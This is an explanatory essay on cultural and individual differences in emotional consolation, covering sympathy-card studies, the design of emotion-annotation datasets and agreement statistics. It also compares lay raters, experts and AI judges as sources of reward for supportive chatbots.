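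Seventy-two percent of the Germans chose the negative card at least once, compared with 37% of the Americans. Germans rated the negative cards 2.64 on average for comfort, on a scale from 1 to 5, while Americans rated them 2.05. Germans rated the positive cards 2.94 and Americans rated them 3.22. The two groups were about equally religious and equally likely to believe in an afterlife, so religious belief is unlikely to explain these differences.

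In the dissertation's data, Germans, like Americans, were more comfortable with the positive cards than the negative ones, but by a smaller margin. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) exaggerates this result when it describes Germans as preferring to send cards about grief rather than uplifting ones. Individuals also varied widely within each country. More than a quarter of the Germans never chose a negative card, while more than a third of the Americans chose at least one. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen German in this study would be more comfortable with the negative cards than a randomly chosen American about 70% of the time.

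### Avoided negative affect

Koopmann-Holm and Tsai explain the difference with affect valuation theory, which Tsai had developed earlier. "Affect" means feelings in general, including moods. The theory distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would ideally like to have and those they want to avoid. It holds that temperament has more influence on what people feel, and culture has more influence on what they want to feel or avoid. It also predicts that people act on these wants. Someone who strongly wants to avoid bad feelings will tend to steer a conversation about death towards something more cheerful, while someone who minds them less can keep talking about the grief.

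Avoided negative affect is the name for how much a person wants not to feel bad. Participants rated 37 feelings from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time") according to how often they wanted to avoid them. The score is

avoided negative affect = average rating of nine negative feelings − average rating of all 37.

The nine feelings range from sad, lonely and fearful to dull and sluggish. The subtraction corrects for people who give high numbers to everything. In a survey of 119 European American and 104 German students, the Americans wanted to avoid all three types of negative feeling more than the Germans did, but nationality accounted for only 3% to 6% of the variation. The evidence was weaker for the claim that culture has less influence on what people actually feel than on what they want to avoid feeling. In the survey, the two groups differed less in their actual feelings than in the feelings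 they wanted to avoid, but in the card-choice study the first difference was as large as the second. Koopmann-Holm suggests that the European debt crisis had temporarily made Germans feel worse.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a group difference passes through a third variable, tested whether avoided negative affect could explain the card ratings. With ratings of the positive cards held constant, Germans were 0.67 points more comfortable than Americans with the negative ones. Germans scored 0.17 points lower on avoided negative affect, and each additional point on that measure went with 0.27 points less comfort. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.05 points (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.116). Adding both avoided negative affect and how bad people actually felt to the regression reduced the national gap from 0.67 to 0.60 points.

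On these figures, the desire to avoid negative emotions accounts for roughly 7% to 10% of the gap, so most of it must have other causes. *What can bereavement cards tell us about cultural differences* (Fradera, 2014) reports that Koopmann-Holm and Tsai attribute this desire to "frontier values" inherited from American pioneers. They found that people who prized things like success and ambition were the most eager to avoid negative emotions. That correlation is consistent with their historical explanation, but it would also be consistent with many others.

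To test whether wanting to avoid bad feelings changes how people console others, which a correlation can't establish, Koopmann-Holm tried to change the desire itself. She had 44 American students respond to unpleasant and neutral photographs with a joystick. One group pulled the unpleasant pictures closer, which made them grow, and the other pushed them away, which made them shrink. Each student then chose twice between a positive and a negative sympathy card. Among those who had pulled the unpleasant pictures closer, 30% chose the negative card the first time and 35% the second, compared with 4% and 9% of those who had pushed them away. In a separate test with 32 students, pushing made students want to avoid negative feelings more than pulling did, without a significant difference in how bad they felt.

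For German students, preparing for the task was enough to produce an effect. Koopmann-Holm explained the task, then faked a computer error before they could begin. Students who had prepared to pull unpleasant pictures closer rated the negative cards 2.78 for comfort, while those who had prepared to push them away rated them 2.21. This milder version did not change how much the Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings, perhaps because they already wanted to avoid them so much that the scale left little room for an increase. The 2014 paper reports an experiment with participants from both countries, in which pushing pictures away also made people less likely to choose negative cards.

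These experiments were small. The 4% in the American one was one student out of 24. In the German one, a control group that had prepared to move the joystick from side to side did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so it is unclear whether preparing to pull or preparing to push caused the difference between those groups.

Even so, the American experiment answers an objection that the national comparison can't. A constructionist could argue that Americans and Germans don't agree on what the acquaintance feels, because "sad" and the German *traurig* may name slightly different categories. But the students in the American experiment all read the same scenario in the same language and were randomly assigned to push or pull the joystick. The joystick might have changed how sad they imagined the acquaintance to be, which the dissertation doesn't report measuring, but a change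 in how they wanted to handle the sadness is the simpler explanation. If so, gᵢ changed while e stayed the same. Rewarding an AI for improving the user's mood would in effect build in the preference of the group that pushed.

### What recipients find comforting

A person who writes to a chatbot about a death is like someone receiving a sympathy card rather than sending one. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai's handbook chapter describes a study in which people imagined losing a loved one and chose between cards they might receive. Given two pairs of cards, 38% of Germans and 16% of European Americans chose at least one negative card.

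The direction matches the results for senders. But only 38% of the Germans chose a negative card even once, so at least 62% preferred the positive card in each pair. A developer who recruited only these Germans and kept the majority label would train the model towards the positive reply, as with American raters. Hiring raters from the user's own country would not have helped the Germans who wanted someone to acknowledge their grief.

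Koopman-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021), in *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, studied recipients on a larger scale, asking 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find various sympathy cards. Americans found the negative cards less comforting than Germans did, and the positive cards more comforting. In two further studies, 118 Americans and 80 Germans picked the pictures that looked most like a compassionate face, and the researchers combined each group's choices into an image. The American image was happier and less sad than the German one. How much people wanted to avoid negative feelings again explained part of the difference in both the cards and the faces.

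Hernandez and colleagues used the face task in Mexico and the United States, and also asked people to describe a compassionate response in their own words. Mexicans were more likely than US participants to mention sharing the other person's emotion, and their compassionate face was sadder. In earlier studies they review, Chinese participants, like Germans, expected a compassionate face to mirror distress, while the Ecuadorian face showed sadness and happiness about equally.

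Participants in Germany, China, Ecuador and Mexico were all less keen to avoid negative feelings than Americans were. That might mean Americans are unusual, but each comparison was with the United States, so the results don't show how the other four countries differ from one another. This should still concern developers whose raters are mostly American, because the kind of consolation those raters prefer may differ more from what other users want than the kind preferred by raters from elsewhere.

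The participants in these card studies were imagining a loss, and real mourners may react differently. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, Calderwood and Alberton (2022) drew on interviews with parents whose child had died. The parents consistently recalled "stupid" or "insensitive" remarks, so the researchers examined 170 sympathy cards to see whether the cards might be a source of them. Some cards implied that grief should last only a few days, or mentioned healing or the dead being with God, but very few passages resembled the unwanted advice the parents described. Classifying replies as positive or negative misses some of what hurts the bereaved, such as unsolicited advice.

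### Distress in Korea and peer support in Singapore

Cultures also have norms about how a person should express distress, and these affect how much sympathy that person receives. According to Hernandez and colleagues, people in Latin America place a high value on expressing emotion, whereas people in East Asia do not. *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress* compared how Koreans and Americans reacted to written accounts of distress. Koreans felt more sympathy when the account included physical symptoms than when it used only emotional terms. Americans felt about the same sympathy for both kinds of account, and more sympathy overall than Koreans did. A Korean and an American rater might therefore disagree about how much sympathy a message calls for before they read any replies.

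People in the same country can also disagree about replies. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) reports a study from Singapore of peer supporters, who offer emotional support without a professional licence and often draw on their own experience. Twelve trained supporters chatted by text with a distressed client simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The screen labelled the client's current emotion, plotted how pleasant and how agitated the client's state was, and suggested replies. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings.

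The professionals repeatedly objected that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early. The first objection is about how well the supporters understood the client, while the second is about the response norm. Two people could see the label "sadness" on the screen and still disagree about whether it was time for advice. With 18 participants and a simulated client, the study can't show how common such disagreements are. It also compares people by role and training, not nationality, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any norm particular to Singapore.

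Sim and colleagues point out that across much of Asia and the Global South, peer support depends on local norms, stigma and social hierarchy. They argue that AI tools often build in professional assumptions about how openly people should express emotion and how fast a conversation should move. A chatbot trained on those assumptions could seem out of place to the person it is meant to help, even if a counsellor would find it skilful.

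### Whether language models follow cultural norms

Models trained on large amounts of human text might already have learned how norms differ. If so, a developer would only have to tell the model who the user is. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this using an earlier survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, the latter from Mexico and Chile. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations.

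The survey covered two kinds of social emotion. Engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame, connect a person to others. Disengaging emotions, such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration, emphasize the person's individuality. European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones, and Latin Americans did the reverse. Latin Americans were also more expressive overall.

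The researchers asked six models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B) to answer the same questions while playing a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They put each question to each model 190 times, for a total of 164,160 answers. Every model expressed engaging emotions more strongly for all the personas. This matched the human results for Latin Americans but not for European Americans, even though European Americans are well represented in the text that models learn from. Three of the six models also made European Americans more expressive overall than Latin Americans, the opposite of the human result.

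The models especially exaggerated warm, engaging emotions, such as friendliness, in the European American persona. This may be because training a chatbot to be pleasant also affects the personas it plays, but the study did not test for causes. If the user whose brother sold their late father's house asked how to respond, a model with this tendency could steer him towards closeness when people like him would more readily express anger.

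The models' answers also varied far less than people's. A model playing a European American gave nearly the same rating each time, and raising the temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, added little variation. So even a model that matched a group's average would not represent most of the people in that group. Addressing the Latin American personas in English instead of Spanish brought all six models closer to the human pattern, so people who write to a chatbot in Spanish may get replies that fit their culture less well.

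All six models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test also measured what a persona would express, not how a model would reply to a person in distress. The results give developers reason not to assume that naming a user's culture in the prompt will produce a reply that fits that culture's norms, but they don't measure how often replies go wrong.

### Attitudes to emotional support from a chatbot

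Some people may not want a chatbot to console them at all. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands in November 2025. In Britain, 59% had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, as had 49% in Spain, compared with about 20% in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Respondents came from an online panel with quotas, so the percentages may not match those of the whole population.

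The researchers asked people who had used chatbots this way about trust, benefits and their use of the technology. British users were the most positive on all three, followed by Americans, and Dutch users were the least positive. People who had never used chatbots this way did not answer these questions, so the survey can't show how the large majority of Germans, who fall into that group, would judge a chatbot's reply.

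Users also differed in what they wanted from the AI. Managing stress and anxiety was a purpose for 49% of them, encouragement or motivation for 43%, and processing their emotions for 41%. In any country, a bereaved user who wants encouragement has reason to prefer P, while one who wants to work through the grief has reason to prefer N.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues checked whether attitudes differed between countries only because different kinds of people had answered in each. The differences remained after they accounted for age, religion, marital status, social standing and other characteristics, but made up only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in attitudes. The researchers conclude that demographics matter more than country. The 4% to 6% figure does not establish this, because most of the remaining variation could be between individuals who share both a country and a demographic profile.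 A developer who knows only that a user is German can predict little about whether that user would welcome a chatbot's sympathy.

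## How annotators disagree when they label emotion

People from the same country also label emotions differently, and datasets that keep each annotator's labels show where they part ways.

### Making an emotion dataset

To make an emotion dataset, researchers collect texts, draw up a list of emotion categories, write instructions and have several people label each text. Then they combine the labels into a final answer. These choices affect how much disagreement they find and how much of it others can see.

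In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters label about 58,000 short English Reddit comments, using 27 emotions plus "neutral". They settled the list over two pilot rounds, dropping categories that raters rarely chose or rarely agreed on, such as "heartbroken", and adding others that raters had suggested or that seemed common in the comments, such as "remorse". They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the agreement they later found.

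Raters saw each comment alone, without its author or the forum section it came from. That probably made the task harder. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which more labels fitted a GoEmotions comment when readers had no context. Raters could choose several emotions, but only ones they felt reasonably confident about. Three people labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three had picked the same emotion. The full data contain 211,225 rows, each with one rater's labels for one comment, so about a third of the comments probably needed the two extra raters.

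Demszky and colleagues kept every emotion that at least two raters had chosen for a comment, and set aside the 7% of comments where no emotion had two votes. Some comments had five raters, so a GoEmotions label is not always a majority label. The comments came from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young men. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and the researchers list the raters' background among the dataset's likely biases. They also cite an earlier study in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions, but that study tested tone of voice, not text.

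*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) collects nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, ranging from social media posts to a novel translated into Algerian Arabic. Fluent speakers rated the intensity of joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust in each text from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). For English, 122 people took part, and each text received 5 to 30 ratings. Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and several other languages each had three annotators, who labelled every text in that language.

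BRIGHTER counts an emotion as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeds 0.5. Suppose five people rate a message for anger. Ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.4, so the final label is "no anger". Ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.6, so the label is "anger" even though three of the five people saw none. Ratings of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 also average 0.6, but the label is "no anger" because only one person saw it. Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual ratings.

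### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. It can be misleading when an emotion is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark grief in 10 of 100 messages, and they both mark only 4 of the same messages. They agree on 88 messages, but in 84 of these neither annotator marked grief.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula

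α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement the annotators actually show, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on the texts at random. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. In the grief example Dₒ is 12%. Two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ about 18% of the time, so alpha is about 0.34. Had each annotator marked grief in half the messages and still disagreed on 12, Dₑ would be about 50% and alpha about 0.76. The annotators disagree equally often in both cases, so a low alpha can partly reflect how rare an emotion is.

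Alpha is popular largely because it works with any number of annotators and can handle missing answers. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that intensity ratings of 0 and 3 count as further apart than 2 and 3. When annotators may choose several emotions, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes two options. Researchers can treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, or they can measure the distance between whole sets of labels. If one person marks anger and another marks both anger and disgust, the first option counts them as agreeing on anger and disagreeing on disgust, while the second counts their sets as a partial match.

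In GoEmotions, annotator agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which is nearly the same as alpha for two annotators, ranges from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.095 for grief. Demszky and colleagues suggest that emotions like grief are often implicit and need more context. Words such as "thanks" clearly signal gratitude, but only "died" and "rip" were strongly associated with grief. Grief was also 30 times rarer than admiration. A model trained on the final labels correctly identified none of the grief comments in the test set. Developers who use this dataset to recognise bereaved users would therefore depend on its weakest category.

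Researchers often describe agreement scores with words like "fair" or "substantial", but James reports that the cut-offs are not universally accepted and that critics find them too rigid for subjective tasks. A low score might come from careless annotators, vague instructions or texts that support several readings.

Muhammad and colleagues used a different measure, which estimates whether a new set of annotators would produce the same combined label. They split each text's ratings into two random halves, derived a label from each half, and counted how often the two labels matched. Over 1,000 repetitions, the halves generally matched more than 60% of the time. This figure tends to rise as researchers add annotators, even if individuals agree no better than before, so a dataset can have reliable final labels when its annotators disagree widely.

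### Where annotators part ways

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) looks for patterns that a single score doesn't show. It starts with 1,677 roughly sentence-length passages from Hemingway's novel *The Old Man and the Sea*, labelled by three annotators, and then checks for related patterns in GoEmotions and the English part of BRIGHTER. The annotators read the whole novel before starting. For each passage they could choose up to three of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, so low that the labels would be unusable by the usual conventions.

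Some of this disagreement disappears on a closer look. Annotators 1 and 3, who labelled most of the book, gave the same first emotion for 42% of passages but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. The remaining differences follow a pattern, which Öhman and colleagues measured with a ratio called lift:

lift = Pr(Annotator 3 marks disgust, given that Annotator 1 marks anger) / Pr(Annotator 3 marks disgust).

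Annotator 3 was 2.41 times as likely as usual to mark disgust where Annotator 1 had marked anger. This ratio is called lift, and a lift of 1 means the two choices are unrelated. Each of them also tended to mark anger and disgust together, with lifts of 2.31 for Annotator 1 and 1.24 for Annotator 3.

When Annotator 1 marked fear, Annotator 3 was 1.52 times as likely as usual to mark anticipation, yet each of them put both labels on the same passage less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated the labels as alternatives, so that a passage about approaching danger showed either fear or anticipation. In BRIGHTER, by contrast, annotators marked anger and sadness together 1.46 times as often as they would have if the two were unrelated. This suggests that many raters would give both labels to the user whose brother sold their late father's house, if the form allowed it.

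Annotators also differ in how many labels they use. For each GoEmotions rater, Öhman and colleagues calculated how many more or fewer emotions the rater chose for each comment than the average of the others who labelled it, then averaged these differences. Comparing raters on the same comments means that no one scores higher just for receiving emotionally complicated ones. Most of the 76 raters with enough data used about as many labels as their colleagues, with half scoring between −0.12 and +0.10. A few used far more. The highest averaged almost two extra labels per comment, and the next highest averaged 0.7.

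Even after adjustment for this habit, raters differed in how they separated similar emotions. Öhman and colleagues tested six pairs, including anger and annoyance, fear and nervousness, and sadness and grief. Some raters marked both emotions in a pair more often than their general use of labels would predict, while others kept them apart, and the same rater could merge one pair and separate another. A rater who marks only "grief" for a bereaved user may think that grief already includes sadness. If so, counting her as a vote against sadness would misrepresent her view. Raters may also mark both emotions in a pair because choosing one brings the other to mind.

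Missing answers can look like disagreement too. Annotator 2 gave an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages and rarely added a second. The form had a separate "no emotion" option, so a blank didn't mean she saw no emotion. The researchers measured agreement with F1, a score that is 1 when two people mark an emotion on exactly the same passages and 0 when they share none. Averaged over the eight emotions, F1 between Annotators 1 and 2 was 0.08 across the whole book and 0.39 on the 184 passages. But F1 between Annotators 1 and 3 also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49, so Annotator 2 may have picked ones that were easier to agree on. The effect of easier passages can't be separated from the effect of missing answers in these data. Her blanks may also have lowered the alphas, depending on how the calculation treated them.

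*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), an earlier paper on the same annotations, attributes Annotator 2's blanks to limited engagement with the task. Yet emotion classifiers trained without her labels were slightly worse at matching the annotators' labels. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it gives some reason not to automatically discard the labels of an annotator who leaves many blanks.

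GoEmotions raters could mark a comment as too unclear to label. They did so in 3,411 rows, about 1.6% of the total, but individual raters' rates ranged from zero to 12.6%. Other annotators found their list of eight official emotions inadequate. For one Hemingway passage, Annotator 1 marked anticipation and fear, while Annotator 3 left the first slot empty and wrote "pessimism". These answers are arguably close in meaning, but they don't overlap when only the eight official emotions are counted.

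BRIGHTER's intensity ratings allow a further distinction. Two people may disagree about whether a message expresses fear at all, or agree that it does and disagree about how much. For the first kind, Öhman and colleagues calculated the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where p is the share of annotators who rated the emotion above 0. H is zero when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly. The average was 0.222 for anger, 0.400 for sadness, 0.432 for surprise and 0.457 for fear or anxiety, which the raw data treat as one category. For the second kind, they took only the annotators who saw the emotion and measured how far apart their intensity ratings were. Here the emotions differed little, from 0.166 for happiness to 0.217 for sadness. So fear stands out because people disagree about whether it is there.

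The low average entropy for anger may partly reflect how seldom anger appears in the texts. Entropy is zero for any text in which no annotator sees anger, so a rare emotion will have a low average even if annotators disagree about the few texts where it might be present.

### Disagreement among similar people

Annotators 1, 2 and 3 were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and research assistants in the same group. Ohman and Koufakou add that two had received most of their education in the United States, and the third had attended English-language international schools. A survey of age, gender, language and occupation would have grouped them together, but their labels still diverged substantially.

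Disagreement is therefore not, by itself, evidence of cultural difference. If an American and a German annotator label a message differently, a researcher has to know how often two Americans differ, and how often two Germans do, before attributing the difference to culture. Öhman and colleagues make no claim about whether culture affects how people perceive emotion, because three annotators can't represent any population. They argue that researchers can test for such effects only if they keep each annotator's labels. The three women's different schooling may still have contributed to their disagreement.

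*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that in content moderation, too, much of the variation in labels comes from how individual annotators respond to particular texts.

The raters for GoEmotions all came from one country and still disagreed a great deal, so choosing annotators from a single country doesn't remove individual differences. It does hide any cultural differences, because nobody can tell from the labels what emotions Americans or Nigerians would have seen in the same comments.

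### "Fear" in three datasets

Even within English, datasets can use the same emotion word differently. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained a single model with separate outputs for GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED, a dataset of film subtitles, and compared all three outputs on the same texts. On 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output predicted fear in 70.8% and the GoEmotions output in 7.6%.

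The two outputs ranked the texts in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mostly in how much fear a text needed to count as fearful. Much of such gaps comes from how common each label was in the training data. Correcting for this alone halved the average mismatch across 30 comparisons. GoEmotions also offers "nervousness" as an alternative to "fear", but combining the two labels barely narrowed the gap.

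The XED and BRIGHTER outputs differed on which texts express surprise, with a correlation of only 0.33 on BRIGHTER texts. One text, in which a bruised speaker is happy to have won, ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise in the XED output and near the 5th in the BRIGHTER output. Changing the threshold cannot reconcile those rankings. When Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, the BRIGHTER output showed more surprise in 2016 and the XED output showed more in 2017.

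The three datasets differ in their texts, instructions and annotators, so the experiment can't identify the cause. It does show that a developer who merges datasets because they all have a "fear" column may be mixing several standards for what counts as fear, even without translating anything.

### Error or a different reading

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, instead of "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all hold. Some odd labels are errors, however, and researchers have three main ways to distinguish these from real differences in interpretation.

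One way to tell slips from settled readings is to have people label the same texts again, because only a settled reading should recur. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of paired chatbot replies on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. But when people saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. These annotators seem to have held steady but differing views, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

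In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones, but 0.68 with each other. Much of their original disagreement therefore can't have come from fixed differences in outlook.

An annotator's labels can change on a second pass even when the annotator is careful. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the narrative function of each, using a scheme the expert had written, then repeated the task twice over periods of weeks to months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, but kappa between the expert's own sets of labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, many changes moved a function one step earlier or later in the story, which random slips would not produce.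 This was one person labelling stories, not emotions. Still, it is a reason for caution about the Hemingway alphas, because without repeat labels we can't tell how much of the disagreement between the three women reflects inconsistency in each woman's own labels. Relabelling is also expensive, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make people tired and careless.

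Another way is to ask annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained each label and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it. Applied to emotion, this test would keep an "anger" label if the rater chose it because the brother sold the house in secret and still stands by that reason a week later. It would flag a "joy" label if the rater can't think why she chose it. The test depends on people being willing to admit mistakes, and some will defend a label simply because it is theirs.

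Annotators' reasons can also reveal differences that aren't visible in their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently. But *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning mostly chose the same label. Both studies concern logical relations between sentences, and feelings may be harder to justify.

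The remaining method is to compare each annotator with the others across many texts. Someone who reads emotion differently will disagree in a consistent way, while random clicking will produce no pattern. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model based on this idea to estimate both how competent each annotator is and where whole groups consistently diverge. But consistency doesn't prove that a reading is legitimate, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also be consistent. The GoEmotions rater with almost two extra labels per comment may see more in a text than others do, or may have missed the request to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about.

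### What three votes can't show

Many emotion datasets have only three votes per text. Suppose two of three raters label the message about the sold house "sadness" and the third labels it "anger". One explanation is that everyone reads the message as sad, but each rater has a one-in-five chance of choosing "anger" by mistake. The probability of this 2–1 vote is then 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38%. Another is that nobody makes mistakes, but a third of people read the message as angry and the rest read it as sad. The probability is then 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or 44%. The vote is almost equally likely under both explanations, so we can learn little from it about which is right.

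A unanimous vote is not much more informative. If a third of people read the message as angry and the rest as sad, three random raters will still all choose "sadness" 30% of the time. If only one person in ten reads it as angry, the chance that a panel includes no such person is 73% with three raters, 59% with five, and about 4% with 30, the most that any English text in BRIGHTER received. More votes make it easier to estimate how common a label is, but, as with the 70–30 vote on replies P and N, we can't tell from the count alone whether people firmly disagree or are all unsure.

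Rater identifiers help more with that problem. The average GoEmotions rater labelled about 2,600 comments, so researchers can learn a lot about a rater's habits even though they know little about how people in general would read any one comment. The English BRIGHTER data have more votes per text but don't identify raters across texts, so Öhman and colleagues couldn't examine raters' habits there. If a developer keeps only the 2–1 count, nobody can later tell whether the vote for "anger" was a slip or a reading that many users share.

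## Lay raters, experts, AI judges and simulated users as sources of reward

Before combining ratings of a reply, the developer has to choose the raters, who could be people hired online, trained counsellors, other language models, or a language model that plays the user. Ratings from these groups reflect different details of the reply and different standards for a good one, and no method of combining ratings can recover a view that none of them reflects.

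Suppose one pool of judges mildly prefers reply P, the one about good memories, and another pool prefers reply N just as mildly. If β is small, training on the first pool nearly eliminates N, and training on the second nearly eliminates P. Even if the developer carefully handles disagreement within each pool, the two resulting chatbots could favor opposite replies.

### Lay raters and experts

Researchers often hire lay people online to judge empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared the judgments of such raters and of AI judges with those of three experts. They used 200 text conversations from four datasets, in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Each dataset had its own questions, 21 across the four, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.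 All three experts answered every question.

They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A 1 against a 3 therefore counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2.

| Who is compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Experts with an AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
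| Experts with lay raters | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The bottom row comes from the paper's main results. The paper's discussion section gives a median of 0.20, but the figures for individual questions fit a median of 0.33, and one is as high as 0.70.

Lay raters also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it turned the person's trouble into something everyone has. One of four lay raters agreed, but the others counted it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one lay rater saw validation or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way. The lay raters for one dataset did not reach the experts' level of agreement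 even after an hour of training, and averaging several lay raters' ratings did not close the gap either.

Another result in the same paper is evidence against treating experts as the better judges. In one dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six questions, lay raters agreed with them more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the lay raters and the people seeking support were being polite. That could explain much of the gap, because weighted kappa falls when one group rates everything more harshly than another, even if both put the replies in the same order. A developer would have to compare rankings to find out whether experts or lay raters know better what users like.

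The experts' agreement shows that they share a standard, but users may not share it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that no framework for empathic communication is universally accepted. One of their four lists of questions draws on motivational interviewing (a counselling method), doctor–patient communication and empathy training, and it treats unsolicited advice as something to avoid. A mourner who expects older relatives to give advice after a death might find this framework's ideal reply evasive. The remark that everyone wishes things were different might even comfort someone who finds solidarity in shared misfortune. The study did not compare raters from different cultures, so it can't show how often such differences occur.

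Lay raters also tend to miss some things. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguish between soothing a user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of it. To soothe the man whose brother sold their late father's house, a chatbot could tell him that his hurt makes sense. To reframe the sale, it could suggest that his brother was short of money, and to endorse his account, it could agree that his brother betrayed him.

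Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. According to two AI judges, both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. Then 94 American adults each read a post with its three replies. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87, the therapist's 2.78 and the default ones 2.73, differences too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers asked about specific behaviours, about three lay raters identified, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked, and 86% of the instances of soothing.

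A reward model trained on those helpfulness ratings would give the friend and the therapist almost the same score. Training would then not discourage endorsement, and could encourage it if endorsing replies happened to sound slightly warmer.

However, the case against lay raters is weaker than the 60% figure suggests. With 30 instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The two experts agreed on endorsement with a kappa of only 0.40, and the 30 instances were the ones they agreed on. The average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41, though averaging makes agreement easier. Chi and colleagues add that endorsement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly, and they did not measure whether it harmed anyone. Whether a friend should take your side is a matter of response norms, and a developer who penalises endorsement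 on expert advice decides that question for every user.

### AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than people, and a developer can put one directly into the training loop. *HEART* (2026) tested them on 300 emotional-support conversations. For each conversation, three people and 16 language models wrote the next message, and human raters and AI judges compared these messages in pairs. The human raters' only guidance was to choose the message that continued the conversation most naturally and empathically. The three AI judges, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, followed a rubric with five criteria, such as whether the message responded to the details of the person's situation. Across 1,125 comparisons, AI judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, and human raters agreed with one another 79.5% of the time.

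An AI judge's agreeing with human raters as often as they agree with each other is no evidence that it represents the range of human views. Among the raters who split 70–30 over P and N, two drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An AI judge that always picks P agrees with a random rater 70% of the time, which exceeds the human benchmark even though the judge never picks N.

Agreement between people and AI fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, where the human raters had no clear consensus and the AI judges' ratings were mixed. When the AI judges and people disagreed, the AI judges more often chose warm messages that would fit almost any conversation, such as "That sounds really tough." A policy trained on this reward could learn to offer every mourner the same general sympathy, which would be a poor substitute for N because N responds to the particular loss.

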